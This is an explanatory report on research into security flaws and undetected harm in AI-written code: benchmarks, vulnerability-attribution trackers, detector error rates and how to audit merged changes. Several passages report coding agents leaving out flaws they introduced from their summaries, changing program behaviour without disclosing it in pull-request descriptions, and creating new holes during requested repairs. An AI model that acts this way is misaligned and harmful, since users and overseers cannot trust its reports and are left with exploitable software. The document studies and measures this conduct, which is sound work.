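Security holes are the clearest case of undetected harm, because the program does everything its user wants until somebody attacks it. For example, in one attempt at a task from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild the part of a Java application that imports data from uploaded archives. It wrote 207 lines, tested them with 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. The code then passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests, which the model couldn't see.

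The code failed all four security tests. It opened each uploaded file with a standard loader that reads data but also creates any program object the file names, so an attacker could upload a file that makes the application do things its owner never intended. Ordinary use would never reveal this vulnerability because ordinary users don't upload such files. Code from two other models used a restricted version of the loader and passed every test.

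Researchers can measure how often AI-generated code is insecure without waiting for an attack, either by having models write code and testing it or by scanning code that people have already published. The share of insecure results ranges from about 2% to well over half, depending on the method.

### Prompts that invite a weakness

This research goes back to *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), which tested GitHub's Copilot when it was still an advanced autocomplete. According to *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), 40% of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable across 89 scenarios covering 18 types of weakness. Every scenario was relevant to security, so the 40% doesn't apply to programming in general.

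A widely quoted later figure comes from Veracode, which sells software security products. Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that more than 100 models introduced vulnerabilities in 45% of cases. The test set has 80 tasks, which Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes as covering four programming languages and four types of vulnerability. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) explains that the 45% is how often models wrote insecure code when they could have written the code securely.

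The average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks* gives the pass rate for each type:

| Type of vulnerability | What can go wrong | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | An attacker can break the encryption | 85.6% |
| SQL injection | Text from a user runs as a database command | 80.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | Text from one user runs as code in another's browser | 13.5% |
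| Log injection | A user can forge entries in the program's log | 12% |

The same models would have failed 17% of the time on a test set split equally between the two types they handled best, and 87% of the time on one split equally between the two they handled worst.

The 45% is also out of date. Veracode (2026) reported in October that the average pass rate had risen to 62%, which means a failure rate of 38%. The best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, passed 73% of the time and failed 27%. The announcement gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. By that figure, the best pass rate has risen by only one percentage point.

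### Code that works but can be attacked

Wu and colleagues tested whether AI-generated code works and whether it withstands an attack. Their benchmark uses 150 real vulnerabilities. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, lists it as the newest security benchmark. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the code that had contained it and gave an agent a description of what the code should do, without mentioning security. They created 450 tasks by doing this three times per vulnerability, removing a function, a whole file or a large part of the project.

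The hidden security tests attack the running program. Security experts rewrote many of them from scratch, because a solution could pass some of the original tests just by including certain comments. Each new test had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the repaired code.

The best of the six models, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and passed the security tests in 25.1% of tasks. The researchers retested four of the other models with one extra sentence asking for secure code.

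| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Without the reminder, about 72% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs were vulnerable, so a user who accepted any program that worked would have accepted a vulnerable one most of the time.

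The models did best on memory errors, with secure working code in 34% of attempts. Preventing these errors usually takes a local check, such as confirming that a list has a tenth item before reading it, and careful programmers add such checks anyway. The models did worst when security depended on a policy that the description never stated. When the program had to withhold certain data, only 0.7% of attempts were secure. The fault may lie partly in the instructions, which didn't say what to withhold, but real users often leave such things out too.

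Like the rates from VERIHARM-BENCH, these rates don't represent everyday work. Every task comes from a place where a developer had already made a serious mistake, so the results also don't show that agents are worse than people. For most of the vulnerabilities, the researchers also favoured cases with large fixes in large projects. Each security test checks only for the original vulnerability.

### What a formal proof shows

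Blain and Noiseux gave each of seven models 500 prompts, 100 in each of five areas where security mistakes are common. Their analysis tool, COBALT, flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting programs. This figure is a simple average of the rates for the five areas: 87% for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for handling input, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography.

For 1,055 programs, or 30%, COBALT also produced a mathematical proof of the flaw. It did this with Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Suppose a program reserves memory for n whole numbers that take 4 bytes each, so it requests 4 × n bytes. If the computer stores that result in 32 bits, the largest possible value is 2^32 − 1, and anything larger wraps round and starts again from zero, like an old car's mileage counter. Z3 looks for a value of n at which this happens, such as 2^30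 + 1:

4 × (2^30 + 1) = 2^32 + 4, which wraps round to 4

The program then has 4 bytes, enough for one number, but writes more than a billion numbers. The extra numbers overwrite whatever was stored next to those 4 bytes.

The proof holds if n can be any 32-bit number and the computer does the multiplication in 32 bits. It doesn't show that an attacker can choose n. Most current computers use 64-bit numbers for memory sizes, so the multiplication would give the right answer on them. Blain and Noiseux turned six of seven hand-picked findings into real crashes or attacks, but such a sample can't show how many of the 1,055 are exploitable. They also founded the company that makes COBALT, and several of the models they tested, such as GPT-4o, were old by 2026.

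### What scanners miss

COBALT had proved flaws in 90 of an earlier set of 250 programs. Blain and Noiseux compared it with six common scanners, including Semgrep and CodeQL. Together, the scanners flagged 2 of the 90, and each warning was about an unrelated risky function in the same code. Their combined recall was therefore at most about 2%.

The 90 flaws are all of kinds that COBALT was built to prove, so this is not the scanners' recall for security holes in general. If some of the flaws can't occur on a real computer, the scanners were right not to report those. Still, no scanner reported any overflow in a memory request, so a clean scan is no evidence that code is free of such overflows. The scans of merged changes in the previous section have the same limit, since one of the main studies there also used Semgrep.

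Explicit security instructions made little difference in this study, lowering the share of flagged programs from 64.8% to 60.8%. Wu and colleagues saw much larger gains from their one-sentence reminder. The older models may explain part of the gap. The choice of prompts may also explain part of it, because the instructions had almost no effect on memory allocation.

### Repairs that pass the checks and leave a hole

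*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well seven agent systems, all running the small, older model GPT-4o-mini, could make insecure Python code secure. Of 1,030 valid runs, 170 (16.5%) produced code that passed the available functional checks but still had a security hole that a person confirmed. In one of these runs, the agent was supposed to stop outsiders from slipping commands into a program. It limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the line that ran the input as a command.

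In most of these cases, the agent failed at the requested task by leaving the old security hole open or closing it badly. In 52 of them, about 5% of all runs, the agent created a new hole, which is a harmful side effect. Some of the systems had a second AI agent review the work, but it often let the problem through. In one case, the reviewer checked that the code was complete but not whether a user could request files outside the permitted folder.

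The same researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and four other recent models in *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026). They confirmed vulnerabilities in 95 of 3,684 valid runs (2.6%), and the agent had introduced the vulnerable code in only 19 of those (0.5% of all valid runs). Better models probably account for much of the improvement, but the sampling also changed. In the first study, the researchers deliberately looked for more examples of the failures they were finding, while in the second they drew tasks at random within each type of weakness.

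Both studies may have missed security holes, because people reviewed only the runs that automatic screening had flagged. They rejected 33% of those runs as false alarms in the first study and 71% in the second. A checker's warnings tend to become less reliable as real faults become rarer, even if the checker stays the same.

### Insecure code spreads

The 95 confirmed security holes came from only 19 of the 150 tasks, with 16 from a single task. Faults in AI-written code cluster partly because agents copy from the code around them.

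Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured how often agents wrote insecure code in experiments published in November. They chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred and where the project contained similar code elsewhere. They removed the code at each place and made two versions of the project, one with the similar code secure and one with it insecure. They gave agents the same request in both versions, then ran an input known to trigger the original error.

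The share of attempts that compiled and withstood this input was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when there was insecure code nearby. All five models did worse, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. A warning not to copy bugs reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application next to finished ones that it didn't depend on. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of secure, working applications by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours. The effect in the C and C++ projects may be large partly because the researchers chose places where there was something similar to copy. In the web applications, agents mainly reproduced the types of flaw found in the neighbouring applications, and flaws that didn't apply to the new task made little difference.

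Many simple calculations assume that faults are independent, meaning that finding one in a project doesn't change the chance of finding another. Suppose an agent adds ten functions to each of 100 projects. Half the projects have secure existing code, and 9% of the new functions there are vulnerable. In the other half, 58% are. These invented rates are close to GPT-5.6 Sol's results, and they average 33.5%. Under independence, the chance that a project gets no new vulnerability would be

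(1 − 0.335)^10 = 1.7%

so about two of the 100 projects would stay clean. In fact about 19 would, nearly all of them projects that were secure to begin with (0.91^10 is 39%, and 39% of 50 is about 19).

Clustering also makes samples less informative. If these 100 projects were a random sample from a larger group, checking all 1,000 new functions would estimate the vulnerability rate only about as precisely as checking one function from each of 290 projects. A rate measured on fresh, isolated tasks may also be too low for old projects that already contain many vulnerabilities. The problem could grow over time if copied flaws are copied again, although Sun and colleagues tested only one step of this process.

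Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks. For 252 of the 450 tasks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, none of the six models produced secure, working code. If the models had succeeded independently of one another at their measured rates, this would have happened on only about 107 tasks.

### Can models recognise their own flaws?

Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of the programs with proven flaws back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Every program was vulnerable, so this test measures only recall, and a model that called all code insecure would have scored 100%.

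In a stricter test, Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether the code they had just written contained any bugs, without mentioning security, and counted an answer as correct only if it identified the specific flaw. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. They can evidently recognize many of the flaws they introduce, but don't avoid them while writing the code.

The agents also seldom mention the flaws unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned a possible flaw in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A user who reads only the agent's summary would almost always miss the problem, but asking for a review would often reveal it.

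### Scans of public code labelled as AI-written

Published code gives a less selective picture than tasks chosen for their risks. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,117 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files from GitHub whose comments included phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". CodeQL reported at least one recognised type of weakness in 861 of them, or 12.1%. The rate was above 16% for Python but at most 9% for JavaScript.

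The count includes every flaw that CodeQL links to an official catalogue of weakness types. Some of these, such as failing to release a resource after use, can cause problems without giving an attacker a way in. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but the first weakness appeared a median of 43 lines below it, so people may have written some of the faulty code. The files date from February 2024, and over 90% are attributed to ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about current coding agents. Developers who credit an AI tool in a comment may also be less experienced than average.

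*Secure Coding with AI* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025) examined code from real ChatGPT conversations. Scanners flagged 114 of 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code. Human reviewers confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 of those pieces, which is 42% of the flagged code and 2.1% of the total. Users had supplied the code containing 25 of the 56 vulnerabilities. If CodeQL's warnings were equally unreliable, the 12% in the GitHub files would fall to about 5%, although the languages and scanners are different.

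### Why 12% and 45% can both be right

The studies divide by different things and count different things.

| Study | Divided by | What counts as vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, 2025 | Answers to 80 chosen tasks | The model writes the insecure version | 45% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol | Attempts to rebuild code that once had a hole | The program works and fails a security test | 64% |
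| Blain and Noiseux | Programs from prompts in five risky areas | COBALT flags the program | 56% |
| Bai and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Attempts to secure insecure code | The code passes functional checks and a person confirms a hole | 16.5% |
| Bai and colleagues, newer models | Attempts to secure insecure code | The code passes functional checks and a person confirms a hole | 2.6% |
| Schreiber and Tippe | Public files that credit an AI tool | CodeQL reports a weakness | 12% |
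| Belozerov and colleagues | Pieces of code in ChatGPT conversations | A scanner flags the code and a person confirms it | 2.1% |

Suppose a model writes 1,000 files, and 200 of them involve a choice like those in Veracode's tasks. The model chooses badly 45% of the time, so 90 files, or 9% of the total, are vulnerable. A scanner finds 60 of the 90 and wrongly flags 60 of the other 910, so it reports a weakness in 120 files, or 12%. With these invented numbers, a test of risky choices gives 45% and a scan of all the files gives 12%, and both are correct measurements of the same model.

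Even the 9% is not the rate of exploitable flaws in deployed software. A flaw is exploitable only if someone is running the program, an attacker can send input to the faulty part, and nothing else blocks the attack. When Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit a program that unpacked archives unsafely, a built-in protection in Python 3.12 stopped them. Much public code is never deployed, and some insecure code never gets past review.

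A low rate per file can produce a high rate per program. If 1% of files had an exploitable hole and the holes were independent, a program with 100 files would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. If holes cluster, as the experiments with insecure surrounding code suggest, fewer programs would have holes, but each of those would have more.

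## How many published vulnerabilities trace back to AI-written code?

The tests in the previous section show how often AI tools write insecure code, but not how many of the flaws end up in software that people use. Researchers can also start with published vulnerabilities. A published vulnerability usually has an advisory, which is a notice describing the flaw, and often a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Neither normally records whether a person or an AI tool wrote the faulty code.

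A group at Georgia Tech tries to count the vulnerabilities caused by AI-written code with a public tracker, Vibe Security Radar, which covers vulnerabilities published since May 2025. ("Vibe coding" is slang for having AI write software and barely reading the result.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the group traced 6 vulnerabilities to AI-written code in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. With about 18 from 2025, the total was 74. According to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, this total ran only to 20 March, so the March figure was incomplete.

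### Tracing a flaw to its author

One case comes from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. Its owner can set it to accept chat messages only from approved senders. Some versions accepted a match on the sender's display name, which anyone can change, instead of requiring a match on the sender's fixed ID. An attacker could get past the check by using an approved ID as a display name.

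Vibe Security Radar traces such cases in five main steps:

1. It loads advisories from public databases.
2. It finds the commit that repaired the flaw, using links in the advisory or a search of GitHub.
3. It uses the SZZ method, described earlier, to find the commit that introduced the flaw.
4. It checks that commit for signatures of 40 AI coding tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's e-mail address.
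5. A language model reads the repair to work out what went wrong, then judges whether the signed commit caused it.

Most advisories drop out at the second step. Georgia Tech SSLab's dashboard, *Vibe Security Radar*, had scanned 46,831 advisories by 24 March 2026, but only 24% of them, or about 11,200, had a traceable fix. It listed 78 AI-linked cases, which is 0.17% of all the advisories and about 0.7% of the traceable ones. If signed AI code were equally common behind the untraceable advisories, there would be about 325 cases in total. This is a rough guess, because many untraceable flaws are in closed-source products, whose developers may use AI differently.

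The weaknesses of SZZ affect the radar too. *Between the Commits* (2026) mentions commits that only reformat code as one source of error, so the radar could attribute a person's mistake to an agent that tidied an old file. The language model should catch most such errors, but Georgia Tech has not published the model's error rate.

The radar can also miss a flaw if the fix only adds lines. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, gives the example of an agent that builds something without authentication. Fixing that may only require adding lines.

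### Is the true number 5 to 10 times higher?

Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that the real number was probably 5 to 10 times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. The only project he named as a basis was OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and seemed to rely heavily on vibe coding. Its developers had removed most traces of AI tools, and the group could confirm only about 20 cases.

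Dividing 300 by 20 gives 15, not 5 to 10, and even 15 holds only if AI wrote all 300 flaws. Zhao doesn't explain how he got 5 to 10. The table shows what the total would be under other assumptions, starting from the 74 confirmed cases.

| Share of OpenClaw's 300 flaws written by AI | True cases per confirmed case in OpenClaw | Total if every project had this ratio | Total if the radar missed nothing outside OpenClaw |
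|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 1,110 | 354 |
| Two thirds | 10 | 740 | 254 |
| Half | 7.5 | 555 | 204 |
| One third | 5 | 370 | 154 |

Zhao's range of 5 to 10 times the confirmed count fits two assumptions: AI wrote between a third and two thirds of OpenClaw's flaws, and AI's role is as well hidden in other projects as it is in OpenClaw. The second assumption is doubtful, because OpenClaw is a useful example only because its developers had removed the traces. If the radar finds every case in other projects, as in the last column, the total is only 2 to 5 times the confirmed count.

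*ASTELD* (2026) describes OpenClaw's security history as unlike that of any earlier open-source project. The number of known flaws grew quickly as more people looked for them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories by 15 April, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 by 15 May. If the group had still confirmed only 20 AI cases by then, the ratio would have doubled from 15 to 30 in about two months, with no change in AI's share of the code.

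OpenClaw's ratio may also be too low for other projects, because its flaws are easier to trace than most. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* recovered the fix for 472 of the 602 advisories, or 78%, compared with the radar's 24% for advisories in general. The radar almost certainly undercounts, but one project isn't enough to tell whether it does so by a factor of 3 or 30.

Zhao also argues that there is a large undercount because AI coding tools are so widely used. He told The Register that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If AI caused only 74 of about 50,000 vulnerabilities, AI code would have to be orders of magnitude safer than human code, which he doesn't find credible.

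This comparison exaggerates the gap. Among advisories with a traceable fix, the AI share is about 0.7%, roughly a sixth of 4%. Published vulnerabilities can also be in code written many years ago, while the 4% describes recent commits. Even if AI code were as risky as human code and always carried a signature, its share of published vulnerabilities would take years to reach its share of new code.

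### Flaws that no multiplier can recover

The radar can miss a vulnerability in AI-written code because nobody has found it, because whoever found it didn't publish it, or because it is public but has no visible sign that AI wrote the code. Zhao's multiplier corrects only for the last of these.

Suppose AI tools have written 4,000 vulnerabilities into public software. People have found 1,000 of them and published 500, and the radar can link 50 of those to AI. Multiplying 50 by 10 gives 500, the correct number of published cases. But that total leaves out the 500 that people found and didn't publish, and the 3,000 that nobody has found. In the formula from the first section, the multiplier corrects for a, the probability of attribution, but not for n or r, the probabilities that somebody notices a harm and reports it. Estimating how many vulnerabilities nobody has found takes other methods,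 such as comparing the results of independent searches.

Far more vulnerabilities can be reported than published. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search for vulnerabilities, had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published entries. Some findings may be duplicates or false alarms, and others may be waiting for a repair. The findings also concern software in general, not just AI-written code.

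### Why a tool that signs its work looks worse

Of the 35 cases from March, 27 involved Claude Code, 4 GitHub Copilot, 2 Devin, 1 Aether and 1 Cursor. Zhao says Claude Code leads mostly because it "always leaves a signature", whereas Copilot's suggestions inside an editor leave no trace.

Suppose two tools each cause 100 published vulnerabilities with traceable fixes. If 90% of one tool's commits carry a signature and 5% of the other's do, the radar will list 90 cases for the first and 5 for the second. A vendor could improve its apparent record just by removing the signature from its commits.

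Real tools differ in labelling by at least this much. Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot's settings file in 92,276 projects, but signs of Copilot in under 0.5% of commits. Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests in the AIDev dataset but left traces in only 843 commits. They attribute this to squash merges, which combine all the commits of a pull request into one and can erase the agent's signature. A squash merge can remove Claude Code's signature too, so its commits don't always carry one.

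The radar's dashboard had cases for only 8 of the 40 tools it monitors. The lack of cases for the other 32 is hardly evidence that they write secure code. Claude Code may also have the most cases because more people use it, or because its code is less secure. Separating these explanations would require knowing how much code each tool wrote and what share of it was signed.

### Recognising AI code without a signature

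Georgia Tech plans to identify AI-written code from patterns in its variable names, function structure and error handling. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) have already tried a similar approach in *AI Code in the Wild*, on the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs.

The program combined five existing detectors of AI-generated text. If the most cautious detector was at least 90% confident that a file was AI-written, the program labelled it as AI. Otherwise it used a weighted average of all five scores. The test set had about 40,000 human-written files and the same number of AI-written ones. The program identified 72.2% of the AI-written files, and 71.6% of the files it labelled as AI were AI-written.

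Because the two groups were equally large, these figures imply that the detector also labelled about 29% of the human files as AI. At that error rate, a project with no AI code would appear to be about 29% AI-written. Wang and colleagues report that 25% of Java files and 27% of C files were AI-written, and that AI introduced somewhat under a quarter of the vulnerabilities. False alarms could account for all of these results.

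The detector's error rate on real projects probably differs from its rate in the test. It labelled only 10% of configuration and data files as AI-written, so it must raise fewer false alarms on those, but it may raise more on other code. All the human files in the test dated from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may partly have been telling old code from new. It also attributed 60% to 68% of contributions in 2022 to AI, although ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several of their main findings depend on the detector's accuracy, and that they deliberately didn't analyse its errors in depth.

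Their security results are also hard to reconcile. AI had introduced a larger share of vulnerabilities than it had repaired in every language when they grouped the data by programming language, but it had usually repaired the larger share when they grouped the data by date.

False alarms distort the count even more when AI code is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 published vulnerabilities came from AI-written code. A detector with these error rates would flag 361 of them, along with about 2,700 from code that people wrote, so only 12% of the flagged vulnerabilities would come from AI-written code. The agent detector of Horikawa and colleagues, described in the first section, had a milder form of the same problem. Researchers could use such a detector to choose cases to examine more closely, but counting everything it flags would replace an undercount with a large overcount.

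### What made the count rise?

Between January and March 2026, the radar's monthly count rose from 6 to 35, a factor of 5.8. The count depends on how many vulnerabilities AI tools have written, the share of those that people find and publish, and the share of those published that the radar can attribute to AI. An 80% rise in each would be enough to produce the whole increase (1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 5.8).

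Khosravani and Mockus found that, in projects with at least one commit attributed to AI, such commits rose from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots. This fourfold rise could explain much of the increase in vulnerabilities. But they count AI use by looking for traces of it, as the radar does, so some of the rise they found may also come from better labelling.

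Small changes in detection rules can greatly change the number of matches. The first text pattern that Khosravani and Mockus used to recognise commits by the coding tool Replit matched 4 commits in one snapshot of public code, while a corrected pattern matched 312,705. The radar's rules may have changed as well. The project's method description lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the verifying model, but recent dashboard entries list GPT-5.4. Switching to a stricter or more lenient model would change the count even if the vulnerabilities stayed the same.

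More searching also raises the count, as it quickly did for OpenClaw. The project's first wave of advisories, which began on 31 January, contained 73. Another 150 followed between 17 and 28 February, and 247 more by mid-April, as more researchers joined in. In late March, five of the ten newest entries on the radar's dashboard were OpenClaw vulnerabilities, so the attention on this one project probably accounts for a noticeable part of the rise.

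Publication delay makes the monthly figures harder to interpret. The security company VulnCheck published *CVE-2026-28464 (GCVE-0-2026-28464)* (2026) and *CVE-2026-28453 (GCVE-0-2026-28453)* (2026), both about OpenClaw, within ten seconds of each other on 5 March 2026. They describe flaws in versions before 2026.2.12 and 2026.2.14. The version numbers appear to be release dates, which would make the fixes about three weeks old at publication. A batch like this can raise the March count even though the flaws were found in February and introduced earlier.

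Delay between adding a vulnerability and publishing it can make the published count rise even when nothing else changes. Suppose a new tool adds 100 vulnerabilities every month, and each month people find and publish 2% of those still unpublished. They will publish 2 in the first month and about 11 in the sixth, because there are more to find. The effect weakens with time, so it probably explains little of the rise in early 2026 for tools that had been in use for a year. It matters more when comparing a new tool with an old one.

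The search for vulnerabilities has intensified since the radar's March figures. Epoch AI found that notable organisations published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July 2026, around five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that Microsoft credited AI discovery for the record 622 flaws it fixed that month. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that the organisations that assign CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs and that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny. Each of these changes would raise the number of AI-linked vulnerabilities on the radar even if AI tools had started writing safer code.

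## How should a random sample of merged changes be audited?

A team can estimate how much harm has gone unnoticed by drawing merged changes at random and inspecting every one it draws, whether or not anyone has complained. User reports, follow-up fixes and published vulnerabilities, by contrast, begin with harm that someone has already noticed.

Inspecting only suspicious changes can't give the rate of harm across all merged changes. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, a scanner flags 50, and reviewers find that 20 of those are harmful. The 40% rate applies only to the flagged changes, which the scanner picked for looking suspicious. The rate across all 1,000 is at least 2%, but how much higher is unknown because nobody has checked the other 950, which could contain no harmful changes or a hundred.

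Complaints have the same problem. The image-sharing site Pinterest regularly measures what share of its views go to rule-breaking content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

A full audit of merged code would go as follows:

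1. List every change that the team merged in a fixed period.
2. Draw changes from the list at random, including ones that people wrote.
3. Remove signs of who wrote each change.
4. Have two reviewers separately inspect and run each change, and record any harm and its severity.
5. Search the issue tracker and later commits to see whether anybody had noticed each harm by a stated date.
6. Restore the authorship labels and calculate separate rates for agents and people.

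The reviewers should examine each change as it was when the team merged it, so that they also find harms that somebody has since repaired. If they find 14 harms, 4 of which the team had already noticed, then 10 were undetected. These counts also give an estimate of n, the probability in the first section's formula that somebody notices a merged harm. Here n would be 29%, but 14 harms are too few for a precise estimate (95% interval 8% to 58%).

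### Which changes go on the list?

Sampling only the changes labelled as AI-written would leave out much of the agents' work. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers. Only 229 had a marker showing that an agent was involved. Another 428 came from the technical lead's account without a marker. Logs covered the period when 342 of those were merged, and showed that an agent had opened 330 of them. At Bashi AI, an audit of only the marked changes would therefore miss about two thirds of the likely agent work.

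Drawing from all 786 pull requests and classifying the authors afterwards is safer, but Bashi AI would then have hardly any human-written changes for comparison. Of the remaining pull requests, 63 came from a bot that updates outside packages, and 66 came from engineers who also used agents and didn't label their work consistently. A team like this might have to compare its agents' work with its own older code or with another team's, and differences between the projects could explain part of any gap.

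A list of pull requests can also count some code twice and omit other code. In October 2026, an agent at Bashi AI merged seven pull requests into working branches, which are separate copies of the code for unfinished work. The combined change of 1,325 lines then reached the main code through an eighth pull request. Seven early commits reached the main code without a pull request. Auditors can avoid both problems by listing the changes that entered the main code instead.

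### Inspecting a change

Reviewers need to know what the user asked for to judge whether an effect is a harmful side effect, but the wording of a prompt can reveal that an agent did the work. Someone outside the review could rewrite all the requests in one plain format, whether they went to agents or people. The size of a change can also reveal who made it. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 89 changed lines for AI-generated changes at Google and 33 for human ones. Asking reviewers at the end to guess whether an agent or a person made each change would show how well this had been hidden.

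Running the code and comparing the files before and after, as in the sandbox tests, can reveal harm that is easy to miss when reading the code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 30 merged agent changes meant to make software faster. They generated tests for the changed lines and ran them on the code before and after each change.

The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 changes. In 10 of these, the difference was intended or didn't matter. In the other 14, the agent had changed what the program does without mentioning it in the description. For example, one change affected a rate limiter, which restricts how often each user can send requests. Once more than 1,024 users were active, the limiter let a restricted user through. None of the tests that came with the pull requests covered the inputs that exposed these 14 changes.

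Qi and colleagues chose the 30 changes from 216 merged speed fixes that also changed a test, and they needed projects that they could build and run without a network or a database. Their result therefore doesn't mean that 47% of all merged agent changes have such a problem. An auditor who samples at random can't replace a difficult change with an easier one without biasing the sample.

Some of the changes will be impossible to run, as 7 of 30 rejected changes were in a separate part of the same study. Suppose an auditor draws 300 changes, can't run 70 of them, and finds 3 harmful ones among the other 230. The rate is 1.3% among the changes that ran, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 24% for the whole sample, depending on how many of those 70 are harmful. The auditor should report both the rate and the range, and have the reviewers at least read the 70 changes.

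Two reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether an effect is harmful, so a third should settle those cases. Both reviewers may also miss the same harm. The next two sections explain how to allow for this.

### What a clean sample can rule out

If a share p of all changes is harmful, the probability that n random changes are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for repeated agent runs. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

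(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So pn is about 3, and the upper limit is about 3/n.

| Harmless changes in a row | Rates above this are unlikely |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A team that audits 300 changes and finds no harmful side effects can only rule out rates above roughly 1%. At a company that merges 10,000 changes a year, up to about 100 could still be harmful. The limit also assumes that the reviewers would have recognised any harm in the sample.

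The rule applies separately to each level of severity. If the 300 changes contain three minor harms and no serious ones, the best estimate of the rate of minor harms is 1% (95% interval 0.2% to 2.9%), and serious harms could still occur in up to 1% of changes.

A more precise estimate takes more reviewing time. If two reviewers each need half an hour per change, auditing 300 changes takes 300 hours in total, and auditing 3,000 takes 3,000 hours. Comparing agents with people takes even more work. If 3% of agent changes and 2% of human changes are harmful, as in the first section's invented company, an audit would need about 3,800 changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

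### Sampling risky changes more often

Auditors can find more harm for the same effort by oversampling risky changes, such as those that delete data or alter permissions, but they then have to correct their estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes, of which 500 are high-risk, and audits 200 of the high-risk changes and 200 of the rest.

| | All merges | Audited | Harmful | Rate | Estimated harmful merges |
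|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 500 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 30 |
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 14 | | 125 |

The estimated rate is 125 out of 10,000, or 1.25%. The raw share of harmful changes in the sample is 14 out of 400, or 3.5%. That is almost three times the estimate because half of the sample is high-risk, compared with only 5% of the merges.

Weighting each audited change by the number of merges it represents gives the same estimate. Each audited high-risk change counts for 2.5 merges (500/200), and each ordinary one counts for 47.5 (9,500/200). Finding one more harmful ordinary change would raise the estimated total by 47.5 and the rate from 1.25% to about 1.7%, so the estimate is quite uncertain. The 95% interval for the ordinary changes (2 harmful out of 200) runs from 0.1% to 3.6%, which alone means the overall rate could be anywhere from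 about 0.4% to 3.7%.

In this example, drawing 400 changes evenly from all 10,000 would give a more precise overall rate than a sample with 200 high-risk changes, because about three quarters of the harm is in ordinary changes. The best split for estimating the overall rate would be about 45 high-risk and 355 ordinary changes. Auditing 200 high-risk changes is useful for estimating their own rate, which it puts at roughly 3% to 10%. An even draw would include only about 20 of them. A team should decide which rate it needs before it draws the sample.

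Scanner warnings and complaints can help define the high-risk group, as long as the auditors also sample the changes that nobody flagged.

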